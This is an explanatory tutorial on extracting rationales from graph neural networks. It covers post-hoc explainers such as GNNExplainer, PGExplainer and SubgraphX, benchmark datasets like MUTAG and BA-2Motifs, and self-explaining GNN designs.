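# Graph rationale extraction: finding the nodes and edges behind a graph model's prediction

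## What a graph rationale is and what it should show

Graph rationale extraction means finding the part of a graph that led a machine-learning model to its prediction. The graph may be a molecule, a social network, or a sentence whose words are connected by grammatical links. The model is usually a graph neural network (GNN), a neural network that takes graphs as input. The rationale is the set of nodes or edges that a method selects as the reason for the prediction.

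Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) attached. Suppose a GNN classifies it as mutagenic, meaning that it causes mutations in DNA, and a chemist asks which atoms led to that prediction. If the answer is the nitro group, it agrees with known chemistry. *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026) lists nitro groups and aromatic amines as direct alerts for mutagenicity, and describes rings as stabilising the alert groups without being alerts themselves. If the answer is a carbon on the far side of the ring, either the model has learned something odd or the extraction method has misidentified the atoms the model used. Much of the difficulty in extracting rationales is telling these two cases apart.

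### How a graph neural network reaches its answer

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Each node starts with a feature vector, which for an atom is often a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the element.

The network then updates these vectors by message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break each layer into three computations. For every pair of neighbours, the network computes a message from their current vectors. Each node then combines the messages from its neighbours, for example by adding them. Finally it computes a new vector from the combined message and its own old vector. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, write the whole step as

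$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\})\big)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$ and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. After one layer, the nitrogen's vector in nitrobenzene reflects the two oxygens and the ring carbon next to it. After two layers, that ring carbon's vector reflects the oxygens too. In general, $k$ layers carry information across $k$ edges. To classify the whole graph, the network pools the node vectors into one, by a sum, an average or a maximum, and a final classifier turns the pooled vector into class probabilities.

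By the last layer, the vectors of several ring carbons also contain information about the nitro group, so we can't tell from the final vectors alone which atoms mattered to the prediction.

### Scores, masks and complements

Most methods give each node or edge an importance score between 0 and 1, and the full set of scores is called the mask. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the rationale as $G \odot M$, the graph $G$ with each edge multiplied by its entry in the mask $M$. A mask is soft if it has fractional entries and hard if it keeps or drops each edge entirely. The rest of the graph is the complement, which papers on spurious correlation call the environment.

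Soft masks are easier to train because a small change in a score produces a small change in the output. But they also produce inputs that don't correspond to anything real, such as a molecule with 0.4 of a bond. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that such values can add meaning or noise that the original graph did not have.

A post-hoc explainer looks for the rationale of an already trained model, while a self-explaining GNN has an extractor that selects the rationale and a classifier that predicts from it. This two-part design comes from work on text. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trained one network to pick short phrases out of a beer review and another to predict the rating from those phrases alone. Self-explaining GNNs use the same design but select nodes and edges instead of words.

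### Sufficient, necessary and small

In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) say a rationale should be sufficient, necessary and small. It is sufficient if the model makes the same prediction from the rationale alone, and necessary if removing it from the graph changes the prediction. It should be small because the whole graph always reproduces the model's prediction without explaining it.

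Even on a tiny graph, a rationale can meet one of these demands and fail another. In an invented example, six nodes form two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, joined by a single edge from 3 to 4. The classifier outputs "positive" exactly when the graph contains at least one triangle.

| Edges in the rationale | Output for the rationale alone | Output for the graph without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
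| 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 | positive | positive | sufficient, not necessary |
| 1–2, 4–5 | negative | negative | necessary, not sufficient |
| 1–2, 2–3, 1–3, 4–5 | positive | negative | sufficient and necessary |
| all seven | positive | negative | sufficient and necessary, but not small |

Suppose a model predicts whether a graph contains a triangle, and the graph has two that share no edges. Either triangle is sufficient for the prediction, but neither is necessary, because deleting one leaves the other. Deleting one edge from each triangle would change the answer, but those two edges aren't sufficient on their own. The smallest rationale that is both sufficient and necessary has four edges, a whole triangle plus one edge from the other. Few people would choose that rationale over both triangles, or perhaps either one. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide which rationales to accept. For the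 Benzene dataset, where the task is to say whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, *NICE* (2026) counts each separate ring as a valid explanation, which in effect drops the necessity requirement.

The same split appears with trained models. Tan and colleagues compared GNNExplainer, which searches for a sufficient subgraph, with CF-GNNExplainer, which searches for a necessary one, on molecules whose label matched the presence or absence of a nitro group on a benzene ring. GNNExplainer's rationales preserved the prediction in 97% of cases, but deleting them changed it in only 72%. For CF-GNNExplainer, deletion changed the prediction in 96% of cases, but the rationale alone preserved it in just 7%. Its rationales contained only the few bonds whose removal breaks the nitro group, and those bonds alone don't form one. A method that optimised both conditions scored 97% on deletion and 100%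 on preservation, with rationales of about 15 edges. A rationale can therefore meet both conditions, but a method that optimises only one may not meet the other.

### The label, the model and the reader

A chemist who asks which atoms decided a mutagenicity prediction can mean at least three things: which atoms actually make the molecule mutagenic, which atoms the GNN used to class it as mutagenic, or which atoms a colleague would accept as a convincing reason. The three answers may be the same for a good model of a well-understood property, but much of the confusion in this literature comes from assuming that they are.

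*PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark of electricity grids, distinguishes explanations of the phenomenon from explanations of the model, using terms from the GraphFramEx evaluation framework. An explanation of the phenomenon identifies patterns in the data that go with the true label, regardless of what the model predicts. An explanation of the model accounts for what the model did, including its mistakes. Which one is appropriate depends on the purpose. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains predicted links in knowledge graphs, focuses on the phenomenon because it aims to uncover the patterns behind true relationships. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on the wrong thing needs an explanation of the model.

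Faithfulness is how well a rationale reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it matches what people consider the right answer. Yuan and colleagues hold that explanations should find the features that matter to the model, whether or not they matter to people. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) takes the same position, because a model may have learned patterns that differ from the human labels. This seems right for auditing, since a faithful rationale that looks absurd exposes a bad model. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a sensible-looking but unfaithful rationale can lead people to trust a model that is misbehaving.

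A subgraph may not be able to show what a model used. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a GNN that had learned to separate mutagenic from non-mutagenic molecules. On artificial graphs, its confidence in "mutagenic" rose with the number of nitro groups, and it tended to predict "non-mutagenic" when there were too few. When this GNN classifies a molecule as non-mutagenic, the reason is that the molecule lacks enough nitro groups, which no selection of its atoms can show.

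### The common objective

To search for rationales automatically, a method needs a quantity to maximise, and most use mutual information. In words, the mutual information between a rationale $R$ and a label $Y$ is how much uncertainty about the label disappears once the rationale is known:

$$I(R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty, and $H(Y \mid R)$ is the entropy that remains after seeing the rationale. If half of all molecules are mutagenic, the label starts with one bit of uncertainty. A rationale that determines the label carries one bit of information about the label. A rationale that makes one of the two labels 90% likely carries about 0.53 bits, and one unrelated to the label carries none.

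On its own this quantity favours keeping everything, since the whole graph contains at least as much information as any part of it. Tai and colleagues therefore give the general objective with a penalty:

$$\max_R \; I(R;Y) - \beta \cdot \text{penalty}(R)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how heavily a larger rationale is penalized. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one extractor keeps 10% of the edges and carries 0.9 bits, while another keeps 50% and carries the full bit. The penalty is the fraction of edges kept, multiplied by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the larger rationale scores higher, 0.95 to 0.89. At $\beta = 0.5$ the smaller one does, 0.85 to 0.75. Setting $\beta$ too high makes the prediction itself worse. When Tai and colleagues raised $\beta$ in a self-explaining GNN on a synthetic dataset, accuracy held at around 95% to 97% under weak penalties and fell to 81% at $\beta = 1$.

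In *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, Miao, Liu and Li (2022) penalise $I(R;G)$, the information that the rationale $R$ carries about the whole graph $G$, instead of the number of edges. They argue that relevant parts vary too much in size for one size limit to suit them all. For example, some of the groups that make a molecule insoluble are a single chlorine atom, while others have ten carbons. Under their penalty, a large rationale is acceptable as long as it carries little information beyond what is needed to predict the label.

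What the objective measures depends on the choice of $Y$. Ying and colleagues explain an already trained model and use the label it predicted, so their objective is about the model. Miao and colleagues train a self-explaining model and use the true label from the dataset, which makes their objective about the data. In both cases, mutual information measures association rather than causation, so a part of the graph that merely tends to accompany the label can score well.

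The formula also omits necessity, because it has no term for the complement. In the two-triangle graph, one triangle would satisfy it. Tan and colleagues add a separate term that rewards a changed prediction when the rationale is removed.

Maximising the objective by trying every selection of edges is also impractical. A graph with 30 edges, about the average in one common set of molecules, has $2^{30}$ possible selections, roughly a billion. Methods therefore use soft masks and gradual adjustment.

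### The datasets

Four kinds of dataset recur in this field. For synthetic graphs and graphs made from images of digits, the rationale is known from how the data was built. For molecules, researchers have marked rationales using chemical knowledge. The usual sentence graphs have no known or marked rationale. Where marked edges exist, the standard score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked edge has a higher importance score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Tai and colleagues note that the AUC measures plausibility.

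**BA-2Motifs** comes from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). Each graph has a random base, grown by adding nodes that are more likely to link to well-connected ones. Half the graphs have a five-node "house" attached and the other half a five-node ring, and this motif alone determines the class. (The paper's text gives 800 graphs, but its table and Christiansen and colleagues give 1,000.) The rationale for the label is about as clear as it can be, but a GNN may not use the whole motif. A house is a five-node ring with one extra edge across it, so a GNN could separate the classes by detecting the triangle this edge creates. A faithful rationale would then contain only the triangle's three edges, and it would score lower for omitting the rest of the house. Yuan and colleagues call such motifs reasonable approximations of the truth because nobody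 knows whether a trained GNN uses them as intended.

Researchers use the name **MUTAG** for two different collections of molecules. The older one, from Debnath and colleagues in 1991, has 188 molecules. *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph kernels in chemistry, describes them as aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, 125 with high mutagenic activity in a *Salmonella* bacterium and 63 with little or none. Since all of them contain a nitro group, its presence alone cannot separate the classes, although the number of nitro groups or their surroundings might. The newer collection, from Kazius, McGuire and Bursi in 2005, has 4,337 molecules, and *NICE* lists it as Mutagenicity. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses both collections under separate names. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues call the large set MUTAG, while Christiansen and colleagues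 use that name for the small one. The number of molecules is the safest way to tell which set a result refers to.

The marked rationales for the large set are less reliable than their frequent use suggests. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success when their method highlighted a carbon ring along with nitro and amino groups. A year later, Luo and colleagues counted the ring as an error, because rings are common in both classes, and accepted only the nitro and amino groups. Tan and colleagues then accepted only a nitro group on a benzene ring. They argue that amino groups need activation by enzymes that the experiments left out, but they take this from the 1991 paper, which describes the other 188 molecules. They also cite an earlier finding, made on the large set itself, that amino groups barely correlate with the label.

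Tan and colleagues counted 531 molecules with a nitro group on a benzene ring. Of these, 448 are mutagenic, so the pattern is a good sign of mutagenicity. But 1,953 of the dataset's 2,401 mutagenic molecules lack the pattern, so it can't explain most of them. They therefore kept only the 2,301 molecules that fit the rule that a molecule is mutagenic if it has the pattern and not mutagenic otherwise. The filtered dataset fairly tests whether an explainer can find the pattern, but that is a much easier problem than the one chemists have.

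**MNIST-75sp** turns images of handwritten digits into graphs whose nodes are superpixels, small patches of similar pixels. Miao and colleagues describe the known rationale as the patches with nonzero pixel values (the ink), and say its size varies from digit to digit. The dataset is therefore a useful check on methods that always keep a fixed number of edges. However, this rationale leaves out blank space, which helps distinguish a 3 from an 8.

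**Graph-SST2** consists of sentences with a positive or negative sentiment. Yuan and colleagues made each word a node and used a parser to draw edges between grammatically related words. The dataset has 67,349 training graphs of about ten words each and no marked rationales, so readers judge by eye whether the selected words express the sentiment. The node features complicate that judgement because they come from BERT, a language model that computes each word's vector from the whole sentence. A one-word rationale therefore contains some information about the word's neighbours, even after a mask has removed them.

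## Finding the rationale of a model that is already trained

A post-hoc explainer leaves the trained GNN unchanged. It alters the input graph, runs the GNN again, and infers from the new output which nodes or edges mattered. Researchers still compare newer work with three such methods published between 2019 and 2021: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX.

### GNNExplainer: a new mask for each graph

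GNNExplainer tunes a separate soft mask for every prediction. For a graph classifier, Ying and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Assign each edge an adjustable number, which a sigmoid function converts into an importance score.
2. Multiply each edge by its score and run the GNN on the weighted graph.
3. Compute a loss from the GNN's output and the mask.
4. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to lower the loss, then return to step 2. This takes 100 to 300 rounds.
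5. Drop the low-scoring edges.

With $M_e$ for the score of edge $e$ and $\hat{y}$ for the GNN's original prediction, the loss is

$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid G \odot M) + \lambda_1 \sum_e M_e + \lambda_2 \sum_e H(M_e)$$

The first term is low when the GNN still makes its original prediction. The sum of the scores penalises large rationales, and the entropy $H$ penalises scores near 0.5. A graph with ten edges shows why the method needs both penalties. One mask might score every edge 0.5, while another scores five edges 1 and five edges 0. Both sum to 5, so the size penalty is the same. The entropy penalty is ten bits for the first mask and zero for the second, and a threshold can pick out a rationale only from the second.

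In principle, the method should average the loss over many random subgraphs, but it runs the GNN once, on the average of those subgraphs. This shortcut is justified only if the loss is convex, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that for neural networks it isn't. They defend the shortcut on the grounds that the resulting rationales were good in practice.

The rationale may also be disconnected. When a GNN classifies a single node, an edge with no path to that node can't affect the answer, so the rationale tends to be connected. A graph classifier pools all the nodes, so edges in separate parts of the graph can affect the answer. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece in fields such as chemistry, but this would discard one of the nitro groups in a molecule that has two separate ones.

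### PGExplainer: one scoring network for all graphs

GNNExplainer starts from nothing each time, which is slow if there are thousands of predictions to explain. PGExplainer instead trains one small network to score edges and reuses it. Luo and colleagues train it like this:

1. Run the trained GNN on each graph and collect the final node vectors.
2. For each edge, feed the vectors of its two end nodes to the scoring network, which outputs a number $\omega$.
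3. Use $\omega$ to draw a random weight for the edge.
4. Run the GNN on the weighted graph and compare the result with its original prediction.
5. Adjust the scoring network, but not the GNN, to bring the two predictions closer. The size and entropy penalties apply here too.

The random draw stands in for a coin flip that keeps or drops the edge. A real coin flip would give gradient descent nothing to work with, because a small change in $\omega$ usually leaves the outcome unchanged. PGExplainer therefore draws a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and computes a smooth version:

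$$\hat{e} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega}{\tau}\right)$$

Suppose $\omega = 1.1$, which corresponds to a 75% chance of keeping the edge, and the draw is $\epsilon = 0.1$. With the temperature $\tau$ at 0.1, the weight is practically zero, which effectively removes the edge, while with $\tau = 2$ the weight is 0.37. Luo and colleagues lowered $\tau$ from 5 during training but stopped at 2, because smaller values can make the network hard to train. The GNN therefore received fractional edge weights throughout.

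Once the scoring network is trained, explaining a new graph takes a single pass through it. Luo and colleagues found this up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer, not counting training time. Sharing one network across graphs also helps the method find patterns that recur in them. As they trained the network on more examples, its AUC rose and varied less.

However, the network scores each edge using only the vectors of its two end nodes. In the graph of two triangles joined by an edge, the triangles are mirror images, so matching edges get identical scores. PGExplainer therefore can't keep one triangle without the other.

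### SubgraphX: searching connected pieces

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, argue that you can't infer the importance of a subgraph from the importance of its individual edges. Their method, SubgraphX, scores whole connected subgraphs. There are far too many to score them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used in Go-playing programs.

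The search starts from the full graph and removes one node at a time, along with its edges. If a removal disconnects the graph, the search keeps only the largest connected part. Each run ends when the subgraph is below a size limit, and the search does 20 runs, each starting from the full graph. At each step, it favours removals that led to high scores in earlier runs, with a bonus for promising ones it has rarely tried. The rationale is the highest-scoring subgraph below the size limit.

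The score is a Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and divides a group's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. Here the winnings are the GNN's probability for its original prediction. The candidate subgraph $R$ counts as one player and every other node as another. Imagine the players joining in random order, and note how much the probability rises when $R$ joins. The average rise over all orders is the Shapley value:

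$$\phi(R) = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S \cup R) - f(S)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of players, $S$ is a set that could have joined before $R$, and the fraction is the chance that exactly those players did.

In the two-triangle graph, let the candidate be the triangle 1-2-3, so that the other players are nodes 4, 5 and 6. The candidate raises the output from 0 to 1 unless it joins last, when the other three nodes have already formed a triangle. It joins last in a quarter of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.75. Deleting it from the full graph would have given it a score of zero, because the other triangle would remain.

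Computing exact Shapley values took more than ten hours per molecule, so SubgraphX samples 100 sets of players instead. It considers only nodes close enough to the candidate for the GNN's layers to connect them. It leaves a node out by setting its features to zero rather than removing it, since GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure.

### Choosing between the three

Yuan and colleagues timed all three methods on 50 molecules averaging 25 atoms. They also measured how far the prediction fell when they removed the rationale.

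| | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per molecule | 16.2 s | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 77.8 s |
| Fall in prediction on removal | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Access to the GNN | gradients | gradients and node vectors | inputs and outputs |
| Connected rationale | not guaranteed | not guaranteed, though an optional penalty encourages it | always |

On these figures, PGExplainer takes less total time than GNNExplainer from the 23rd molecule onwards. For a handful of predictions, training it isn't worth the time. SubgraphX is the slowest, but it works on a model that returns only probabilities, provided the user knows how many layers it has.

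The removal score somewhat favors SubgraphX, because a Shapley value is higher for subgraphs whose absence lowers the prediction, while GNNExplainer's loss has no term for that. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) tested sufficiency instead, and no method did best on every dataset. The paper recommended GNNExplainer or RCExplainer, which uses the GNN's decision regions to choose edges. GNNExplainer has the advantage of tuning its mask on the graph it explains, but this makes its rationales less repeatable. On the 4,337-molecule mutagenicity set, the ten-edge rationales from two GNNExplainer runs had an overlap of about 0.47 (shared edges divided by all edges chosen in either run), compared with between 0.62 and 0.75 for PGExplainer.

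A connected rationale is easier to read and suits a chemist looking for one functional group, but it is a poor fit when the evidence is scattered. For example, Miao and colleagues tested graphs whose class depended on whether they contained two or three house motifs. A connected rationale covering all the houses would have to include the irrelevant nodes between them.

### SeeExplainer: scoring edges in groups

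Several explainers from 2026 try to capture how edges work together without SubgraphX's long search. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents SeeExplainer, which divides the graph into groups, then tests each group once. The motivating example is the nitro group, whose two nitrogen–oxygen bonds have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

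To form the groups, the method picks the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most neighbours as centres, where $n$ is the number of nodes, and attaches every other node to a nearby centre. It then tries to split each group in two around its two best-connected nodes. It keeps the split if the edges-per-node ratios of the two parts add up to more than the ratio of the original group.

Nitrobenzene has nine non-hydrogen atoms, so there are three centres. The nitrogen and the carbon attached to it have three neighbours each, so they are the first two centres. Suppose the third is the carbon on the opposite side of the ring. The two oxygens join the nitrogen, and the ring divides into two groups of three carbons. The nitro group has two edges and three nodes, a ratio of 0.67. Splitting off one oxygen would leave two groups with ratios of 0.5 and 0, so the nitro group stays whole.

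SeeExplainer next deletes each group, and each edge between groups, and records how far the GNN's output falls. The rationale includes every group and edge whose deletion lowers the output by more than the average fall from deleting single edges of the original graph. The method needs no training, and the user doesn't have to set the size of the rationale.

Chen and colleagues measure fidelity as the GNN's output for the rationale alone minus its output for the graph without the rationale, so the score rises with both sufficiency and necessity. SeeExplainer scored highest on all ten datasets with both types of GNN they tried. The table gives some of the results for one type, the graph isomorphism network, in percentage points. Eig-Search is an earlier method that builds a subgraph from selected edges.

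| Dataset | SeeExplainer | Eig-Search | PGExplainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 64.2 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 1.1 |
| Mutagenicity (4,337 molecules) | 78.6 | 55.6 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| NCI1 (activity against cancer cells) | 69.8 | 41.9 | −0.8 | 4.4 |
| DD (proteins) | 95.7 | 72.1 | 25.0 | 29.5 |

The margins are large, but the comparison is uneven. The scores are averages over five settings that remove between 50% and 90% of the graph. The other methods had to shrink their rationales to fit each setting, while SeeExplainer returned the same rationale every time, whatever its size. A bigger rationale can more easily score well on both halves of the measure. The threshold also favours larger groups, since it compares the effect of deleting a whole group with that of deleting one edge. The experiments leave out SubgraphX, the most obvious rival. The output used is the GNN's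 score for the true label, so when the GNN misclassifies a graph, the rationale supports an answer the GNN didn't give. On ENZYMES, one of the ten datasets, the two GNNs were right only 40% and 34% of the time.

Removing parts of the method gives better evidence that the groups matter. On MUTAG, fidelity fell from 64.2 to 16.1 without the edges between groups and to 11.5 without the groups, so the full method scored far more than the two reduced versions combined. On Mutagenicity, the full method scored 78.6, less than the combined scores of the reduced versions (50.6 and 47.1).

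SeeExplainer also can't detect when one group can substitute for another. In the two-triangle graph, it would make each triangle a group. Deleting either triangle doesn't change the prediction, and neither does deleting any single edge, so no group beats the threshold and the rationale is empty.

*FSX* (2026) combines the sensitivity of the GNN's output to individual message flows with a score for graph structure. It reports that removing its rationales lowers the prediction score more than removing rationales of the same size found by earlier methods. However, it needs access to the GNN's internals, while SubgraphX needs only inputs and outputs.

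### Questions about unfamiliar graphs

With all these methods, it is hard to tell why a prediction changes. A GNN trained on whole molecules has not been trained on a nitro group by itself, or on the fractional bonds of a soft mask. If its prediction changes on such an input, the missing atoms may have been important, or the input may just be too different from the training data. Setting features to zero, as SubgraphX does, doesn't avoid this problem. In BA-2Motifs, Yuan and colleagues give every node a vector of ones, so a node of zeros is just as unlike the training data as a missing node.

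Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, measured the effect on BA-2Motifs by varying the weights of the motif edges and the base edges separately. The GNN was accurate only when both weights were near 1. In one case, weights of 0.9 on the motif and 0.3 on the base, about what an explainer would try, flipped a correct classification. Accuracy also fell sharply when only the motif remained. Since the base is random and carries no information about the class, the strangeness of the altered graphs is the more likely cause. This may help explain why GNNExplainer's AUC on this dataset, averaged over ten separately trained GNNs, was just 0.515, where guessing gives 0.5.

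STORE trains a copy of the GNN to handle weighted graphs, then explains the copy. An ordinary explainer first selects a large set of edges in each training graph. STORE gives those edges high random weights and the others low ones, trains the copy on both the original and the weighted graphs, and repeats with smaller selections. STORE raised PGExplainer's AUC from 0.672 to 0.758 on BA-2Motifs and from 0.533 to 0.774 on MUTAG. GNNExplainer improved little, and it did slightly worse on the Benzene dataset.

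The copy's rationale may well differ from the original's. The proof that they match assumes that both models are close to the best possible accuracy and that each graph has one correct rationale. Neither assumption is safe for a model whose reasoning is in doubt. On MUTAG, the original GNN could classify molecules well even with low weights on the marked edges, which suggests that it relied on something else. A copy trained to focus on the selected edges could hide that reliance.

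*NICE* (August 2026) traces part of the problem to the mask itself. The experiment used the marked rationales as masks, so that a bad selection couldn't be to blame, and the GNN's representation of the graph still shifted. Multiplying an edge by a score below 1 shrinks the message that travels along it. If $\eta_e$ is edge $e$'s share of the total squared message size in a layer, then

$$\frac{\text{message size with the mask}}{\text{message size without it}} \le 1 - \sum_e (1 - M_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

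For instance, if edges that carry half the total get a score of 0.2, the layer's message size falls to 52% of its original value or less. This shrinkage accumulates across layers, and the prediction may change because the signal is weaker, regardless of what information the edges carried.

NICE therefore replaces part of each message with random noise of the same length. A score of 1 leaves the message intact and a score of 0 makes it pure noise, but its expected squared size stays the same. The method then looks for the smallest amount of restored signal that brings back the original prediction, and credits each edge with its contribution along the way. Across eight datasets, this improved average recall by 8.67% and AUC by 7.57% over the best earlier method. However, the GNN was not trained on messages that point in random directions, so the noisy messages still differ from its training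 data in ways other than size.

### Whether to explain the model or retrain it

Miao and colleagues think the post-hoc approach itself is the problem. It first trains a GNN on whole graphs, and the explainer must then find subgraphs that suit this fixed GNN. They argue that this generally gives worse results than training the extractor and the classifier together, as they do in GSAT, their self-explaining model.

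They support this with three observations from runs with ten random seeds. On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's loss stayed high and its rationales were poor, which they attribute to a GNN that can't process subgraphs properly. On Mutag, PGExplainer and GraphMask (which learns what edges each layer can do without) found good rationales in the first five to ten passes over the data, but the rationales then got much worse as the loss kept falling. A user without marked edges to check against wouldn't know when to stop training. Results also varied widely depending on which GNN was being explained, even though all the GNNs were accurate. Kosan and colleagues also suggest joint training, after finding that post-hoc rationales change under small amounts of noise.

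Joint training, as in GSAT, produces a different model, so its rationales don't show what the existing GNN relied on. This is true even if GSAT starts from the existing GNN's weights, because training changes them. Someone auditing a GNN that is already in use, and that they can't retrain, therefore needs a post-hoc method.

The reply also weakens part of Miao and colleagues' evidence. They judge rationales by AUC, a measure of plausibility, but a faithful explainer should give different answers for two equally accurate GNNs that use different edges. The falling loss on Mutag is harder to dismiss. The explainer got better at producing weighted graphs that triggered the right output, while moving away from the marked edges. Those graphs may show what the GNN relies on, or they may trigger the right output only because of how the GNN behaves on inputs absent from its training data. The loss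 is the same either way.

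## Building a classifier that predicts only from the part it selects

A self-explaining GNN chooses its rationale on the way to its prediction, so nobody has to search for one afterwards. The model is one function inside another:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The extractor $e$ takes the whole graph and returns a rationale, and the classifier $g$ predicts from that rationale. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, describe the common designs in this form. (CAL, a model that targets spurious sub-structures, departs from it by giving its final classifier the whole graph after training.)

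Training adjusts the selector and the classifier together, using the true labels. The classifier therefore learns from partial graphs, which an ordinary GNN receives only when someone tries to explain its predictions.

### One molecule, step by step

Nitrobenzene has nine atoms, leaving out the hydrogens, and nine bonds: six in the ring, one from the ring to the nitrogen, and two from the nitrogen to the oxygens. A typical model that scores edges processes it as follows, with invented scores:

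1. A GNN passes messages over the whole molecule and gives each atom a vector.
2. For each bond, a small network takes the vectors of its two atoms and outputs a number, which a sigmoid converts into a score. Suppose the nitrogen's three bonds score 0.95 and the six ring bonds score 0.2.
3. The model uses the scores to weight the bonds or to decide which ones to keep.
4. The GNN runs again on the reduced molecule, starting from the original atom features. If the scores serve as weights, a message along a ring bond shrinks to a fifth of its size.
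5. The classifier pools the new atom vectors and outputs the probability that the molecule is mutagenic.
6. During training, the model compares this output with the true label and adjusts both the extractor and the classifier.

The extractor performs steps 1 and 2. In GSAT, the self-explaining model of Miao and colleagues, the extractor and classifier share one GNN and differ only in their last layers. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) consider this a drawback in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, because the same network has to handle both whole graphs and weighted ones.

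The scoring network in step 2 has the same design as PGExplainer's and the same limitation. It gives matching edges identical scores in the graph of two joined triangles.

Another problem is that the scores remove bonds but not atoms. If the model drops all six ring bonds, the six carbons still enter the pool in step 5, so the classifier can count them. To reduce this leak, Azzolin and colleagues weight each node's final vector by the average score of its edges before pooling.

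For some tasks, no set of edges is a good rationale. Azzolin and colleagues built graphs of red and blue nodes in which the label says whether red nodes are at least as numerous as blue ones. GSAT classified 99% of them correctly, but a subgraph can't express this rule. They therefore add a linear model that works on the summed node features, and a small network that combines its output with the GNN's. On the colour task, the combined model relied on the linear part alone and stayed at 100% when the test graphs had a different random structure, while SMGNN, a self-explaining GNN without the linear part, fell to 85%. On a task that depends only on motifs, adding the linear part raised SMGNN's accuracy from 65% to 82% on one set of unfamiliar base graphs but lowered it from 62% to 43% on another.

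### Scoring nodes or edges

A model can instead score nodes, by feeding each node's vector separately to the scoring network. Dropping a node also removes its edges. Node scores suit sentences and images, where the evidence is a word or a patch of ink. Edge scores are more common and make finer distinctions. They can separate two chemical groups that share an atom, for example.

The scorer also needs information about where an edge is in the graph. GISST, an earlier self-explaining GNN, scores edges from the raw features of their end nodes, without message passing. A bond between two carbons then gets the same score wherever it appears. If all the nodes in a graph have identical features, every edge gets the same score, so the scores can't rank them. Azzolin and colleagues left GISST out of two of their synthetic tests because it couldn't extract meaningful rationales there. They built SMGNN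 to fix this by combining GSAT's extractor with GISST's penalties.

### Soft weights, top-k selection and sampling

The simplest option is to use the scores as weights. Gradients then flow through every step, but the classifier still receives every edge. A ring bond with a weight of 0.2 carries a weak message that later layers can amplify. The pattern of weights can also give the classifier information that isn't in the graph. *Combining Stochastic Explainers and Subgraph Neural Networks can Increase Expressivity and Interpretability* (Spinelli, Guerra and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem "introduced evidence" and uses hard masks to avoid it.

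One way to get a hard mask is top-k selection, which keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring edges. The result is a real subgraph of a known size, but the scores are hard to train. A small change in a score rarely changes which edges are in the top $k$, so the loss usually stays the same and its gradient doesn't show how to adjust the scores.

Spinelli and colleagues get around this with a straight-through estimator. The model rounds each score to 0 or 1 when it makes a prediction, but computes gradients as if it hadn't rounded them. These gradients are for a slightly different function from the one the model computed, but they can still train the extractor.

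One method selects several subgraphs from each graph, containing between 5% and 75% of the edges, and gives them all to the classifier. It combines them into a heatmap, which serves as the explanation. In an example from BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset of houses and rings, the heatmap included fewer irrelevant edges than subgraphs chosen with random noise. Accuracy on five standard datasets was about the same as for models that use random subgraphs. However, the largest subgraph contains three-quarters of the edges, so the classifier isn't limited to the edges that the heatmap highlights.

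The other way to get a hard mask is to sample it, using each edge's score as the probability $p$ of keeping that edge. During training, the classifier gets the graph sometimes with an edge and sometimes without it, so if the edge matters, its presence or absence changes the loss.

Sampling blocks gradients too. Suppose the model keeps an edge with probability $p$, and the loss is $L_1$ if the edge is kept and $L_0$ if it is dropped. The average loss, $pL_1 + (1-p)L_0$, changes smoothly with $p$, with slope $L_1 - L_0$. But a single draw gives only one of the two losses, and a tiny change in $p$ almost never changes the draw. Computing the average exactly would require running the model on every possible subgraph, and there are far too many.

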